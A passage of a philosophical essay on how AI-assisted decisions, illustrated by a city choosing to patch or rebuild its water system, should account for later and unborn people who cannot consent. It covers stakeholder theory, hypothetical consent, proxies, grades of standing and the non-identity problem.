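# Counting future people in AI-assisted decisions when they cannot consent

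## Later people, stakeholders and AI-assisted decisions

Governments and firms often make decisions whose burdens fall partly on people who cannot consent: children, people who will move to a place or take over a job decades later, and people who are not yet born. What the living owe to these people is an old question in philosophy, economics and law. It is now also a technical question, because public bodies and companies use AI systems to forecast the effects of their choices, recommend an option and sometimes carry it out. Someone has to decide which people these systems count and how.

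### Patch or rebuild

An official might ask an AI system whether to patch or rebuild a city water system that runs on old pumps and control software nearly as old. The patch keeps the old program, adds new code so it can exchange data with modern sensors, and replaces the worst pumps. The rebuild replaces both the program and the machinery. The patch is much cheaper this year but costs more over thirty years, because every repair has to work around the old program, fewer and fewer engineers understand it, and the city eventually has to replace it anyway. Engineers call this technical debt, meaning future work created by choosing a quicker but poorer solution now.

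San Francisco's Muni Metro trains have run since 1998 under a control system that uses 5.25-inch floppy disks. The technology site TechSpot reports that the system was meant to last 20 to 25 years and that the replacement contract, with Hitachi Rail, is worth $212 million. The city's transit agency, SFMTA, predicts on its *Train Control Upgrade Project* page that the work will be completed in 2034. Meanwhile, it has to keep programmers who know the languages of the 1990s. Jeffrey Tumlin, as the agency's director, called this "a technical debt that stretches back many decades", in remarks reprinted in Trains' *San Francisco train control project seeks to retire system using floppy disks*. A passenger born in 1998 will be 36 in 2034. The people who bought the system may well have chosen sensibly given what they knew, but those now paying for its replacement and keeping it running in the meantime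 are largely different people.

An AI system that answers the official will probably use consequence reasoning, which means listing the people each option affects, estimating the effects and weighing them to choose an option. A city can follow this procedure without believing that only consequences matter morally. Later people can be left out at any step. The list may include only present ratepayers, or the estimate may stop at the end of the budget period. Even if both are complete, the weighing may give a harm thirty years away too little weight to change the answer.

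The Suffolk County Water Authority on Long Island, which maintains 6,100 miles of water mains, faces a similar decision. According to WSHU's *Suffolk County Water Authority uses AI to prevent water main breaks* (2026), the authority approved a two-year, $135,000 contract with BlueConduit, a predictive analytics firm. BlueConduit's model uses past breaks, pipe age and material, soil chemistry, weather and land use. It scores each main on how likely it is to fail and how much a failure would affect the surrounding community. Staff decide what raises the second score. Doug Carpluk, an engineer at the authority, gave the examples of a hospital, a pump station, a school, a nursing home and a dialysis center, all of which serve people today. He also justifies the purchase by its near-term savings. A break costs $6,000 to $10,000 to repair, so the system pays for itself if it prevents seven to ten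 in a year. This is sensible budgeting, and sound mains help later residents even if no score counts them. But as Carpluk describes them, neither the score nor the savings calculation accounts for the people who will maintain those pipes in 2056.

Suffolk's system makes forecasts, and people draw up the replacement plan. The term "AI-assisted decision" covers systems that forecast, which is the most modest role, systems that recommend an option, and systems that act under delegated authority. Atlanta's use of AI for road repairs comes close to recommending. The startup CYVL scans the streets with laser pulses and AI, and the city uses the results to help decide where to spend repair money. In WSB-TV's *Atlanta partners with CYVL to use AI and radar* (2026), the firm's chief executive says that a person always looks before the city paves a street. If the waterworks gave its system authority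 to act, it would delegate the choice within limits, and the system would order the pumps, book the crews and write the patch.

The system's role affects who can still notice that an affected party was left out. An official who receives a ten-year forecast can ask for a thirty-year one, but if the system only recommends "patch", the official has to reconstruct what went into that recommendation. When the system acts alone, the first person to notice the omission may be the engineer who opens the code decades later.

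### Three classes of later people

Later people are all those who will bear a decision's effects but whom nobody can ask now, whether or not they have been born. Future people are the later people who are not yet born. This division is too coarse for the arguments that follow, so it helps to separate three classes.

Some later people are already alive. A five-year-old in the city cannot consent to a thirty-year plan and will be 35 when the large bill arrives. The engineer who will inherit the control software may be a student in another country today, and the city could write to her if it knew who she was.

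Other later people will be born whatever the city decides. They include a child whose mother is already pregnant, and someone who is born next year in a distant town, to parents the waterworks never affects, and moves to the city at twenty.

The decision also affects who is born. A rebuild brings in several hundred workers for some years, and a few of them meet partners and stay. Higher water rates lead other families to move away. In each case, children are born who would not have existed if the city had chosen differently.

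Arguments about harm apply to these classes in different ways. One can ask whether the five-year-old, or the child already on the way, would fare worse under the patch than under the rebuild. That comparison is impossible for someone who exists only because the city patched, since that person would not have existed under the rebuild. This is the non-identity problem. Arguments about consent instead separate the five-year-old from the unborn. She will one day be able to say what she thinks of the plan, and until then her parents may speak for her. The unborn have no such representative unless an institution creates the role. Discounting, the practice of reducing later costs when comparing them with present ones, depends only on when the costs occur, regardless of which class bears them.

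The official cannot sort the residents of 2056 into classes, but she can forecast that some number of households will pay higher bills. That forecast is the same whoever those households are, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether it is enough.

*The Challenge of Future Generations for Business Ethics* distinguishes generations that overlap with the present one from future generations. It suggests that firms attend to the overlapping ones, which avoids difficulties such as non-existence and non-identity. *Why firms are unable to think about future generations*, from the business school Esade, defends a similar focus on the "next" generations, which overlap with the present one or follow shortly after. It argues mainly from motive, since managers and their stakeholders already care about clean water for the next generation but managers can hardly be expected to plan for the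 year 3415.

The focus on overlap seems right about motive, but it helps less with the non-identity problem than it appears to, because overlap depends only on when people live. A girl born two years after the city's decision may be alive at the same time as the official for decades, and her birth may still have depended on what the city chose. The focus on overlap removes the puzzle only for people already born or conceived.

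### Stakeholders who cannot bargain, complain or leave

A party whose interests a decision affects, and who is therefore thought to deserve consideration in it, is usually called a *stakeholder*. R. Edward Freeman established the term in management with his 1984 book *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*, although he traces the idea to earlier work at the Stanford Research Institute. In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, Freeman (2004) recalls that he and James Emshoff, while preparing a course for AT&T executives in the late 1970s, defined a stakeholder as "any group or individual that can affect or is affected by" what a corporation sets out to achieve.

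As worded, the definition includes later people, because the patch affects them and nothing requires them to be alive. But the purpose Freeman goes on to give is narrower. Managers needed an explicit strategy for any group with power over the firm, and for any group that felt the firm's effects and could "reciprocate". He describes the approach as rooted in managers' practical concern with how to identify, analyse and negotiate with key groups, but managers do not negotiate with later people such as the ratepayers of 2056.

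Present residents can bargain with a waterworks, as its unions and large customers do. They can complain to the press or a regulator, vote, or move away. Managers learn from any of these what a group wants, and have a reason to respond even if they feel no moral duty to. Later people will have the same powers eventually, but not when the decision is made. In thirty years they may complain loudly and leave in large numbers, but by then the patch will be three decades old and the officials who chose it will have retired.

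Freeman also holds that stakeholder interests have to move in the same general direction over time. This is plausible for parties who deal with each other every year, since a firm that squeezes its suppliers soon has worse suppliers. It is much less plausible for today's ratepayers and those of 2056. Today's ratepayers can keep the whole saving from the patch, and they have no repeated dealings with the later group through which the loss would come back to them.

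A defender of stakeholder theory has two decent replies. The first is that the opening premise of Freeman's own summary requires no reciprocity. Under that premise, managers must consider how they affect other people and how other people might affect them, whatever their firm stands for. The second reply is indirect reciprocity, which *The Challenge of Future Generations for Business Ethics* also draws on. On this view, people repay what they received from their predecessors by passing something on to their successors. The city uses reservoirs that earlier taxpayers built, so it owes later taxpayers a sound waterworks.

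Both replies give a reason to count later people, but neither gives those people a way to press their claim or shows the managers what they would want. So later people fit the definition of a stakeholder well enough, but the practice based on it depends on stakeholders who can respond.

The same gap appears where designers of AI systems have borrowed the stakeholder concept. Value-Sensitive Design, a widely used method for building human values into technology, counts anyone who interacts with a system or its output as a direct stakeholder, and anyone the system affects as an indirect stakeholder. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that this definition determines who gets considered during design, and therefore what counts as a problem. They also find it too generous, since it would give the owners of for-profit prisons a place in the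 design process. Later people count as indirect stakeholders if the system affects them, but the definition doesn't establish how strong their claim is.

A narrower definition of stakeholders would exclude later people. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) defines secondary stakeholders as those who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. A later person, such as an engineer in 2056, has neither a contract nor influence. The paper draws on interviews with twelve secondary stakeholders, including researchers, developers, activists and data workers, about their own experiences with AI. It describes meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs, informedness, consent and agency, each of which requires the ones below it. An unborn person cannot be informed, and therefore cannot reach consent or agency either.

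*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that even living communities rarely take part in the design of systems if they have no direct link to commercial interests, including where developers expect the systems to affect them. This inference rests partly on statistical tests that showed no significant differences, which is weaker support than a measured gap. Outside stakeholders took part mainly through prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), both of which require someone who can use the system today.

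### What AI assistance changes

Planners neglected later people long before AI was available, but there are three reasons to consider AI-assisted decisions separately.

An AI system optimises what its objective or prompt contains. If the official asks for the cheapest way to keep the water running within the current ten-year budget, the request settles the choice in favour of the patch before any analysis starts. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, representing need as a predicted cost and risk as a probability. It is easy to overlook that somebody chose these measurable substitutes once the system presents a ranking. In the waterworks, "cost" may have been narrowed to "cost to this budget" several steps before the official sees a figure.

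The instructions also come from present users. Ji observes that assistance usually serves a task, preference or goal, and that most accounts of good assistance assume that the goal is already formed. Ji is concerned with people whose aims are still taking shape, such as a student choosing a career, so the argument needs some extension to cover a city that decides for others. Ji's observation that research on human oversight tends to focus on the operator who uses the system, and much less on the person subject to the result, applies directly. A waterworks could have an attentive, well-trained official checking every recommendation and still have nobody checking on behalf of the residents of 2056. An assistant that served the official's stated goal more faithfully would not solve this problem.

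The remaining reason is that a shared AI system can repeat the same omission across many decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred cities face the patch-or-rebuild choice, and that each city's human planner has a three-in-ten chance of forgetting the thirty-year cost. If the planners work independently, about thirty cities leave it out, and each can learn of its mistake from a neighbour that included it. If all hundred instead use the same system with the same prompt template, and the template has a three-in-ten chance of leaving the cost out, the expected number of omissions is still thirty. But the actual number is either zero or a hundred, and if it is a hundred, no neighbour has a different answer to compare. Real cities would vary their prompts, so the result would fall somewhere between these two cases. A shared template also means that one added line could bring later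 maintainers into a hundred decisions at once, which advice to individual planners is unlikely to achieve.

What that line should contain depends on five questions. The first, consent, is whether anything can stand in for the agreement that the people of 2056 cannot give. One possibility is hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give under specified conditions. The second is whether people who do not exist yet can have standing, the status by which a party's interests must be counted, or its claims answered, in a decision. This is open to dispute. The third is what costs the patch passes on, and to whom. A cost caused by a decision now and borne by later people is a deferred cost. The fourth, weight, is how much such a cost counts beside one that falls this year. A city can grant later people full standing and still discount their losses almost to nothing. The fifth, representation,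 is who speaks for later people while the choice is still open. They need a proxy, a person, office or system that speaks or decides for a party who cannot do so, and an AI system is one candidate.

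## Consent, and what can stand in for it

If the ratepayers of 2056 could agree to the patch today, the city would have much less to justify. Consent makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon who cuts open a stranger commits an assault, but the same cut is treatment if the patient has agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that many philosophers speak of the moral "magic" of consent for this reason.

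Consent counts only if the person is able to make the decision, understands what she is agreeing to, and is free to refuse. The companion entry *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that ability depends on the task, so a five-year-old may be competent to choose her breakfast but not a thirty-year plan for pumps. Freedom to refuse separates consent from good treatment. A competent adult may turn down an operation that her doctors recommend and that would help her, even after repeatedly agreeing to it. Consent gives her control over what others do to her, even when they mean well and are right about the medicine.

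### Why later people cannot give it

The student abroad who will inherit the control software is a competent adult who might understand the patch better than most city councillors do. But nobody knows who she is, so nobody informs her and she has no chance to refuse. She may still be able to give some consent before she starts work, because when the city offers her the job in 2050, she can read the code and decline. If the city shows her the code honestly and she accepts, she consents to her own labour, but not on behalf of the households whose bills pay her salary.

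The five-year-old exists and the city knows where she lives, but she lacks the competence to consent, and explaining the plan to her would not change that. A child who will be born whatever the city decides cannot meet any of the conditions in 2026, because she does not exist yet. The same is true of people who will exist only because of the patch, but if one of them successfully refused it, she would never have been born. She can object to the bill, but it is hard to say what it would mean for her to veto the decision.

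In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Martin Gunderson (2008) concludes from such cases that it is confused to say future people consent, or fail to consent, to anything done now. He is writing about germ-line engineering, which changes genes that descendants inherit. He argues that only those who can in some sense consent have a right not to undergo treatment without consent, so the unborn have no such right.

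This answers the complaint that the city has overridden a refusal, but it does not show that the city owes fewer reasons to people who cannot answer. An infant cannot consent to surgery either, but other rules still restrict the surgeon, and someone must justify the operation on other grounds. An argument from absent consent should therefore treat the missing consent as a missing justification, without claiming that the city has violated a right to be asked.

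### The argument and its limits

The argument can then run as follows.

1. Anyone who imposes a serious cost on a person without that person's consent needs a special justification for doing so.
2. Later people cannot consent to a decision taken now.
3. The patch imposes a serious cost on later people.
4. So the patch needs a special justification.

A justification is special in this sense if it would count as a reason for the person who bears the burden. The fact that the patch saves somebody else money does not qualify on its own.

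The third premise is easier to dispute than it looks. A city that lets its pumps wear out could reply that it has imposed nothing on later residents and has merely declined to give them new pumps. This reply is somewhat plausible for the pumps but much less so for the software, because the patch adds code that someone will later have to work around and then remove. The argument is therefore stronger for the part of the 2056 bill that comes from what the city built than for the part that comes from what it failed to replace.

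The argument would rule out almost every lasting act if it were read as a ban. Søren Holm, a bioethicist on whom Gunderson draws, observes that people routinely make decisions with far-reaching effects on their descendants, such as which country to live in, and that these do not seem to be a problem. The ban would cover the rebuild, which commits later residents to machinery they did not choose. It would also cover doing nothing, because the pumps would then fail and later residents would not have agreed to that either. Since the ban would rule out every option, it would not help the official choose.

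But this shows only that the patch needs a justification, and the other options can need one too. That conclusion would be of little use if every choice needed an equally strong justification, but in medicine the requirement varies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent tends to grow with an intervention's risk and impact, how much it involves disputed values, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. Parents who emigrate mostly share the results with their children, whereas the ratepayers of 2026 keep the saving from the patch and leave the bill to others. Nobody from 2056 can supervise them.

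A harder objection is that living people do not consent to public works either. A change in traffic rules can alter accident rates on a large scale, yet few would demand that every citizen agree to it first. A resident of 2026 who hates the rebuild will still pay for it. Later people therefore differ from living ones in being unable to vote or complain yet, rather than in lacking individual consent. Those powers give public decisions some of the legitimacy that consent gives private ones. The first premise should therefore cover only people who have neither consented nor had any say in the procedure, which makes it easier to defend than the original wording.

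### Whether a benefit can justify an unconsented harm

Later people also receive benefits without their consent, and Holm points out that the missing consent would have to be just as much of a problem for benefits. Gunderson argues that it would be absurd to let a child be born with Tay-Sachs, a devastating genetic disease, on the ground that the child would not have consented to the prevention. The city's present residents never consented to the reservoirs they drink from. This might lead the official to weigh benefits and harms together, reasoning that the people of 2056 will pay more for water but inherit a richer town, and so gain on balance.

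A case that Seana Shiffrin published in 1999 counts against offsetting harms with benefits in this way. A man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, but he can only do so by dropping gold bars on them from the air. One of the bars breaks the arm of an islander called Unlucky. Shiffrin thinks that Unlucky may claim damages even if the gold is worth more to him than an unbroken arm.

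If a rescuer breaks a swimmer's arm while pulling him out of the water, the swimmer has no such claim. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'* reconstructs the argument, the cases differ because the rescuer caused a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, while Wealthy caused a harm to provide a pure benefit, one that removes no harm. Shiffrin holds that the first is generally permissible without consent and the second generally is not. For example, one may burn someone's arm to keep his face from burning, but it is less clear that one may do so to make his face staggeringly attractive. On her view, harm and benefit are not measured on a single scale. Harms are conditions, such as pain and injury, that put a person's circumstances at odds with his will, and extra wealth does not simply cancel them.

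The MIT notes raise several doubts. Wealthy might have killed someone, and that risk may explain much of the reaction to the case. A critic can also keep a single scale and give losses more weight than gains. If losses count double, a harm of 100 needs a benefit of more than 200 to outweigh it. This explains much of the asymmetry, but it implies that enough gold would justify injuring Unlucky's arm. Another explanation is that the swimmer would have consented and Unlucky might not have. Shiffrin answers that the asymmetry remains even when consent is equally likely in both cases, but that is a claim about intuitions, which not everyone will share.

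Many readers will also think Shiffrin's conclusion goes too far. She accepts that all parents are liable for harms that come with existence, because they impose the burdens of a life on a child who has not agreed to them. Readers who are more confident that this conclusion is false than that her premises are true will reject a premise.

The official can still use the distinction despite these doubts. The city resembles the rescuer if it spends the saving from the patch on replacing lead pipes that would otherwise poison the same later residents, and Wealthy if it spends the saving on a concert hall they will enjoy. If the ratepayers of 2026 keep the money, the city has a weaker case than either, because Unlucky at least got the gold. In Shiffrin's example, Unlucky's claim is for damages, which suggests that a city could lighten its burden by leaving a fund for the repairs.

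### Silence and hypothetical agreement

A patient who holds out her arm when a nurse approaches with a needle has tacitly consented. Her gesture counts as consent because a convention gives it that meaning and because she has a real chance to pull her arm away. The silence of people not yet born meets neither condition. Some invoke presumed consent to defend taking organs from the dead unless they had registered an objection. Presumed consent relies on an easy way to opt out, and critics call it a fiction even then. People not yet born when a decision is made have no way to opt out of it.

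A person who moves to the city in 2046 comes closer to consenting. She could compare towns, and if the city publishes what its waterworks will cost, her arrival might count as accepting that cost. Staying is weak evidence that someone born there accepts it, because leaving to avoid the water bill would mean giving up work and family.

Hypothetical consent does not require anyone to speak or stay silent. The best-known version is John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the choosers as trustees for particular people about whom they know no morally irrelevant facts. Rawls meant the original position for choosing a society's basic principles, so applying it to pumps is a stretch. If we did, the choosers would not know whether they were acting for a household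 of 2026 or one of 2056. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are equal numbers of each and that we ignore discounting.

| | Household of 2026 pays | Household of 2056 pays | Average | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | $1,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Rebuild | $4,000 | $2,500 | $3,250 | $4,000 |

A chooser who minimises the expected bill chooses the patch, while a cautious chooser who judges each option by its worst position chooses the rebuild. Rawls expected choosers to be cautious, and some of his critics replied that a natural gambler would choose differently. So the veil alone is not enough to determine what later people would agree to, because the answer depends on an attitude to risk that the theorist has to supply.

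It is also unclear who should be behind the veil. If the choosers all belong to one generation and know it, they can gain by passing burdens on to later ones. If they include everyone who will ever live, then who the choosers are depends on what they choose. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, finds no plausible account of who is in the original position that works for future people.

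Even if someone solved all this and showed that every household would have chosen the patch, that would not bind any of them, according to Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973). A hypothetical contract, he writes, "is no contract at all". In one of his examples, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, the household of 2056 might have accepted the patch based on the forecasts of 2026, but by the time the bill arrives it knows how the pumps turned out.

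Dworkin separates antecedent interest, the best bet given what one knows beforehand, from actual interest, the bet that turns out to win. An AI system that forecasts pump failures can at most show that the patch is in later households' antecedent interest. That makes the patch a sensible bet, but the city is risking those households' money.

Dworkin thinks hypothetical consent is sometimes relevant. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether he would agree to a transfusion, because the answer reveals how his will was inclined at the time. The student engineer has a will of this kind, and a survey of engineers might provide some evidence of it. The unborn have no such will, so a claim about what they would accept works like the claim in Dworkin's poker example. Two players discover in mid-hand that the deck is a card short, and one says that the other would have agreed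 beforehand to throw the hand in. He really means that throwing it in is fair, and he could have said so without mentioning agreement. Rawls's own defence is close to this. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls says that the conditions built into the original position are ones that people do in fact accept, or could be persuaded to accept by reflection. The veil is then a way to gather reasons for a decision, without adding any consent to them.

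T. M. Scanlon's version removes the ignorance. On his account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. The official might test the principle that a city may pass costs to later residents whenever this lowers present bills. With the figures above, a household of 2056 can object that it pays $2,500 more under the patch than under the rebuild. A household of 2026 can object to the opposite principle, because the rebuild costs it $3,000 more than the patch. If only the size of the loss counted, the official would choose the patch. But Scanlon also allows objections based on fairness, and the later household has a good one, because the people who benefit from the saving have arranged for someone else to pay for it.

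No one has agreed to anything in this exercise. Its result depends mainly on the word "reasonably", as Arrhenius and Andersson observe in *Contractualism and Future Generations*. In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen discusses the resulting objection that the test is redundant, because if the patch is reasonable to reject for being unfair, its unfairness already counted against it. A contractualist can answer that the test still changes how the official reasons, since she has to state a single household's objection and cannot outweigh it with a sum of small savings to many others. Finneron-Burns argues that future people can take part on these terms. Corey Katz replies that a person who owes her existence to the decision could reasonably find it justifiable, so the test may condemn the act without showing that it wronged her in particular.

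David Enoch defends a more modest use of hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He divides the value of autonomy into sovereignty (having the final say over one's own affairs) and non-alienation (living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments). The household of 2056 cannot have the final say over a choice made in 2026, but the city can still try to leave it a waterworks that fits at least some of what its members care about.

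Gunderson would object that nobody knows what future people will care about, since cultures, technologies and the outcomes of political debates all change. He adds that we can imagine someone rejecting any supposedly universal good. He is right that this defeats a claim of presumed consent. It is a weaker objection to the claim that affordable clean water is in nearly everyone's interest, but that claim is no longer about agreement.

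### Later approval and proxies

On Gunderson's view, the residents of 2056 would not be consenting to the patch if they looked back and endorsed it. Some philosophers once justified paternalism by the later gratitude of the person it helped, but Gunderson sides with their critics. Consent works by giving permission before the act, and a right would protect nobody if its holder had to wait to see whether she would waive it later. If a thief takes someone's property and the owner later approves, the thief has still stolen it, and the owner's approval is closer to forgiveness than to consent.

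An accurate prediction of approval cannot stand in for consent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses algorithms and language models that may one day predict, very reliably, that patients will be glad to have had a treatment they now refuse. The refusal would still stand under the requirement of informed consent. A prediction that cannot replace an existing patient's consent also cannot supply consent for someone who does not yet exist. An official may reasonably use it as evidence about welfare, however.

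Medicine has a more practical substitute for consent. When a patient cannot decide, a proxy decides for her under one of two standards. Substituted judgment requires the proxy to choose what the patient would have chosen, based on her known values. For example, a daughter might refuse a blood transfusion for her unconscious mother, a lifelong Jehovah's Witness, even if the daughter thinks refusing is a mistake. The best-interests standard requires the proxy to choose what is best for the patient, so the same daughter might accept the transfusion.

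Substituted judgment requires a proxy who knows what views the person once had on such matters. Gunderson, following the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, concludes that it cannot work for people who were never competent, and certainly not for people born far in the future. That leaves the best-interests standard, but he points out that the patient's consent then "drops out of the picture". A proxy who says what future people would want is therefore claiming knowledge she cannot have. She can defend a judgment about what would be good for them, and she should present it as her own.

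The five-year-old's parents already act as her proxies, but they have a conflict of interest. They pay this year's water bill, and under the patch she pays for part of their saving when she is 35. The unborn have a further problem, because they can neither appoint nor dismiss a representative, as *Democracy and Future Generations* notes on the Blog of the APA.

### Approval that the decision itself produces

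All of these substitutes refer to what later people want or would accept, and a decision can change that. Suppose a city must choose between two school systems, and children who grow up in either one will rate it at eight out of ten and the other at four. If the city promises to choose whatever later people approve of, either choice will keep the promise, so their approval gives no reason to prefer one system to the other.

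Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has formed it to fit the options available to her. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) observes that consent is extremely important and often suspicious, then turns to adaptive preferences. The suspicion usually concerns people whose circumstances wore down other wishes they had or might have had. Future people's preferences can be fully adapted to their circumstances before they are old enough to resist.

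Suppose a country's schools give every child from 2030 the same AI assistant as the main source of knowledge. The assistant answers from the sources it ranks highest and rarely shows the rest. Minority traditions, abandoned theories and most of one side of several old disputes gradually disappear from view. (The related loss of variety in models' training data is a separate problem.) By 2056 the first pupils are adults. They like the assistant and do not miss the ideas it left out, because they never saw them.

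Ji borrows some useful terms for this from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she knowingly confronts a consequential choice, converts when something coercively moves her to a new outlook, and drifts when inertia or procedure carries her along. Ji worries that AI systems can leave the outward signs of opting in place while people drift, but grants that a life someone drifted into may prove satisfying. In the case of the pupils of 2030, it was their parents' generation that drifted, and the pupils themselves have known nothing else.

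None of the substitutes for consent handles this case well. The pupils' silence in 2056 is not tacit consent, because they cannot object to an omission they do not know about. Hypothetical agreement requires someone to choose which values the imagined pupils hold, and filtered values may give a different answer from unfiltered ones. The pupils' endorsement is sincere, but it comes from an education that left out the evidence against it. Only a best-interests proxy can criticise the assistant, and she needs a view of what is good for people that does not reduce to what they like.

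A defender of the assistant will find that view paternalistic, with some reason. Every upbringing shapes preferences. Children who learn to read tend to be glad of it, and nobody discounts their gladness because their upbringing shaped it. Every generation also loses things that its successors do not miss. Few people today can navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone feels deprived as a result.

These cases differ in whether the people affected can discover the alternative. Someone who cannot navigate by the stars can find a book about it and judge whether the skill is worth having. A reader can imagine life without reading, and can read what defenders of such a life have written. The graduates of 2056 would have to look for the missing material through the same assistant that left it out. A fairer test of their approval is whether they would still approve after learning how they came to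 do so and seeing some of what they had missed. Nobody can run that test in 2030, but a school system can make sure that somebody could run it in 2056, for instance by keeping the original sources open and teaching pupils to search them unaided.

Gunderson makes a similar point with a different argument. Because we don't know what later people will value, he proposes protecting their moral autonomy, the ability to reflect on moral considerations and act on the result. This is not perfectly neutral, since a community could prefer certainty to reflection and resent having the choice. But it avoids the circle because it requires no guess about what the graduates will conclude. Because of the circle, the graduates' contentment is poor evidence of whether they are better or worse off. Their discontent would be equally poor evidence if the assistant had taught them to despise it.

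### The burden that remains

In the waterworks case, later residents cannot consent, so the city may not write that they accept the patch or that they have raised no objection. It may use imagined agreement or predicted approval only to present some further reason, which it must state. The city could write that the patch saves each household $3,000 this year, but that is a reason for the households of 2026. If it wrote that the money saved will replace the lead pipes, a household in 2056 could recognise that as a reason, although it might still dispute the amount.

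If the city can give such a reason, the patch may be justified. But those who choose the patch must supply the reason, because the people who would ordinarily object are not there to do so. The reason must be stronger when the deferred burden is more serious or harder to undo, and when more of the gain stays with the people deciding. If an AI system drafts the recommendation, the official can require it to list each burden that falls on people who had no say, along with the reason offered to them. If the only reason listed is a saving for somebody else, the city has not yet justified the patch.

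## Whether people who do not exist yet can have standing

A city can owe later residents a reason for the bill it leaves them only if people who do not exist yet can be owed a reason at all. Many philosophers doubt that they can. How much this doubt matters depends on what standing would give future people, because the word is used for claims of very different strength.

### Four grades of standing

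The weakest grade of standing is a mention. An AI system that recommends the patch may add that future residents could face higher costs. If the official could delete that sentence without changing any option's score or rank, the system gave those residents' interests no weight in comparing the options. This is hardly standing at all, but it is easy to confuse the two because the recommendation sounds considerate.

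Later people have a stronger status if the system counts their losses in the total that ranks the options. With the invented bills used earlier, the patch is $3,000 cheaper if the system counts only the household of 2026. If it also counts the household of 2056, without discounting, the patch costs $6,000 in total and the rebuild $6,500, so the patch is only $500 cheaper. Slightly different figures would have reversed the ranking. But a larger gain elsewhere can still outweigh the losses of anyone who is merely counted.

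If the later household had a claim that the city must answer, the system's output would state the household's objection, that it pays $2,500 more so that someone else can save $3,000, and leave a space for the city's reply. The recommendation would be incomplete until that reply was written. The city could still choose the patch, but it could not answer by citing the total, because the household's objection is about who gets the saving.

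The strongest grade of standing is a claim that can block an option. Suppose the city decides that no option may leave a later household with a bill above $4,500. The patch would leave that household with a $5,000 bill, so the system removes the patch before ranking the options, however much it would save other people. If the system acts under delegated authority and orders the pumps itself, the city has to build this limit into the system's permissions, because no official will read a warning in time.

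An official can find out which grade of standing a system gives later people by doubling the later household's bill under the patch to $10,000 and running the analysis again. If only the wording changes, the system merely mentions them. If the rebuild moves to the top of the ranking, the system counts them. A system that recognises their claims would require a new reply, and one with a blocking rule would not offer the patch. People can also have one grade of standing without another. A legal limit on poison in groundwater protects people in 2226 even if the model that ranks the options covers only the years up to 2056.

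### The objection from non-existence

The simplest argument against standing is that people who do not exist cannot have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* quotes the philosopher Richard De George, who wrote that future generations "by definition do not exist now" and so cannot now be the bearers of anything, including rights. The economist Wilfred Beckerman drew a larger conclusion, which he and Joanna Pasek defended in *Justice, Posterity, and the Environment* (2001). He argued that theories of justice assign rights to people, and people who do not exist have none, so no theory of justice can protect future generations. He still accepted a moral obligation to take future people's interests into account, though he denied that they have a claim to this.

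Joel Feinberg gave the standard reply in 1974, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. He held that a being can have rights if it has interests for those rights to protect. Nobody knows who will be alive in a century, but short of a catastrophe somebody will be, and those people will need water, air and food. Feinberg compared them to shadowy figures in the distance. A person who can see that the figures are human has a duty not to throw bombs at them, even without knowing who or how many they are.

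The reply doesn't require future people to have rights today. The encyclopedia entry's version assumes that future people will have rights when they live, that their interests at that time will determine those rights, and that present acts can affect those interests. Suppose an engineer installs a faulty pressure vessel in 2026 and it bursts in 2056, injuring a 20-year-old worker. The worker has a right against such injury when the vessel bursts, and it makes little difference that the engineer installed it ten years before he was born.

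The reply concerns only the interests of people who will exist, so it does not give anyone a right to be born. Feinberg accepted that a whole generation could choose to have no children without violating the rights of the children it never had.

Philosophers who hold the will theory of rights doubt that people in the remote future can have rights against people alive today. They define a right as a power to demand or waive what another person owes, and remote future people can never exercise that power over us. On the rival interest theory, a right only has to protect some interest of the person who holds it. The will theory also has trouble with infants, who cannot demand or waive anything, so a city that thinks it owes something to newborns has some reason to prefer the interest theory.

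Beckerman's objection therefore looks weak against the claim that later people will have rights the city can violate. But Feinberg assumes in his reply that present acts can make later people better or worse off, and that assumption is problematic for many of them.

### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit gave the problem its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his Depletion case, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve its resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The welfare levels in the table are invented, and any level above zero represents a life worth living.

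| | Depletion | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| People alive when the community chooses | 82 | 80 |
| Remote people born only under Depletion | 40 | never exist |
| Remote people born only under Conservation | never exist | 80 |

Depletion looks much worse when you compare the two columns as wholes, but it is hard to find a row in which anyone loses by it. Only the people in the top row have a figure in both columns, and they gain from Depletion. The argument that Depletion is not wrong is as follows.

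1. The people who live centuries after Depletion would never have existed if the community had chosen Conservation.
2. Their lives are worth living.
3. A choice harms a person only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. So Depletion does not harm these people.
5. A choice is wrong only if it harms someone who does or will exist.
6. Depletion harms nobody else either.
7. So Depletion is not wrong.

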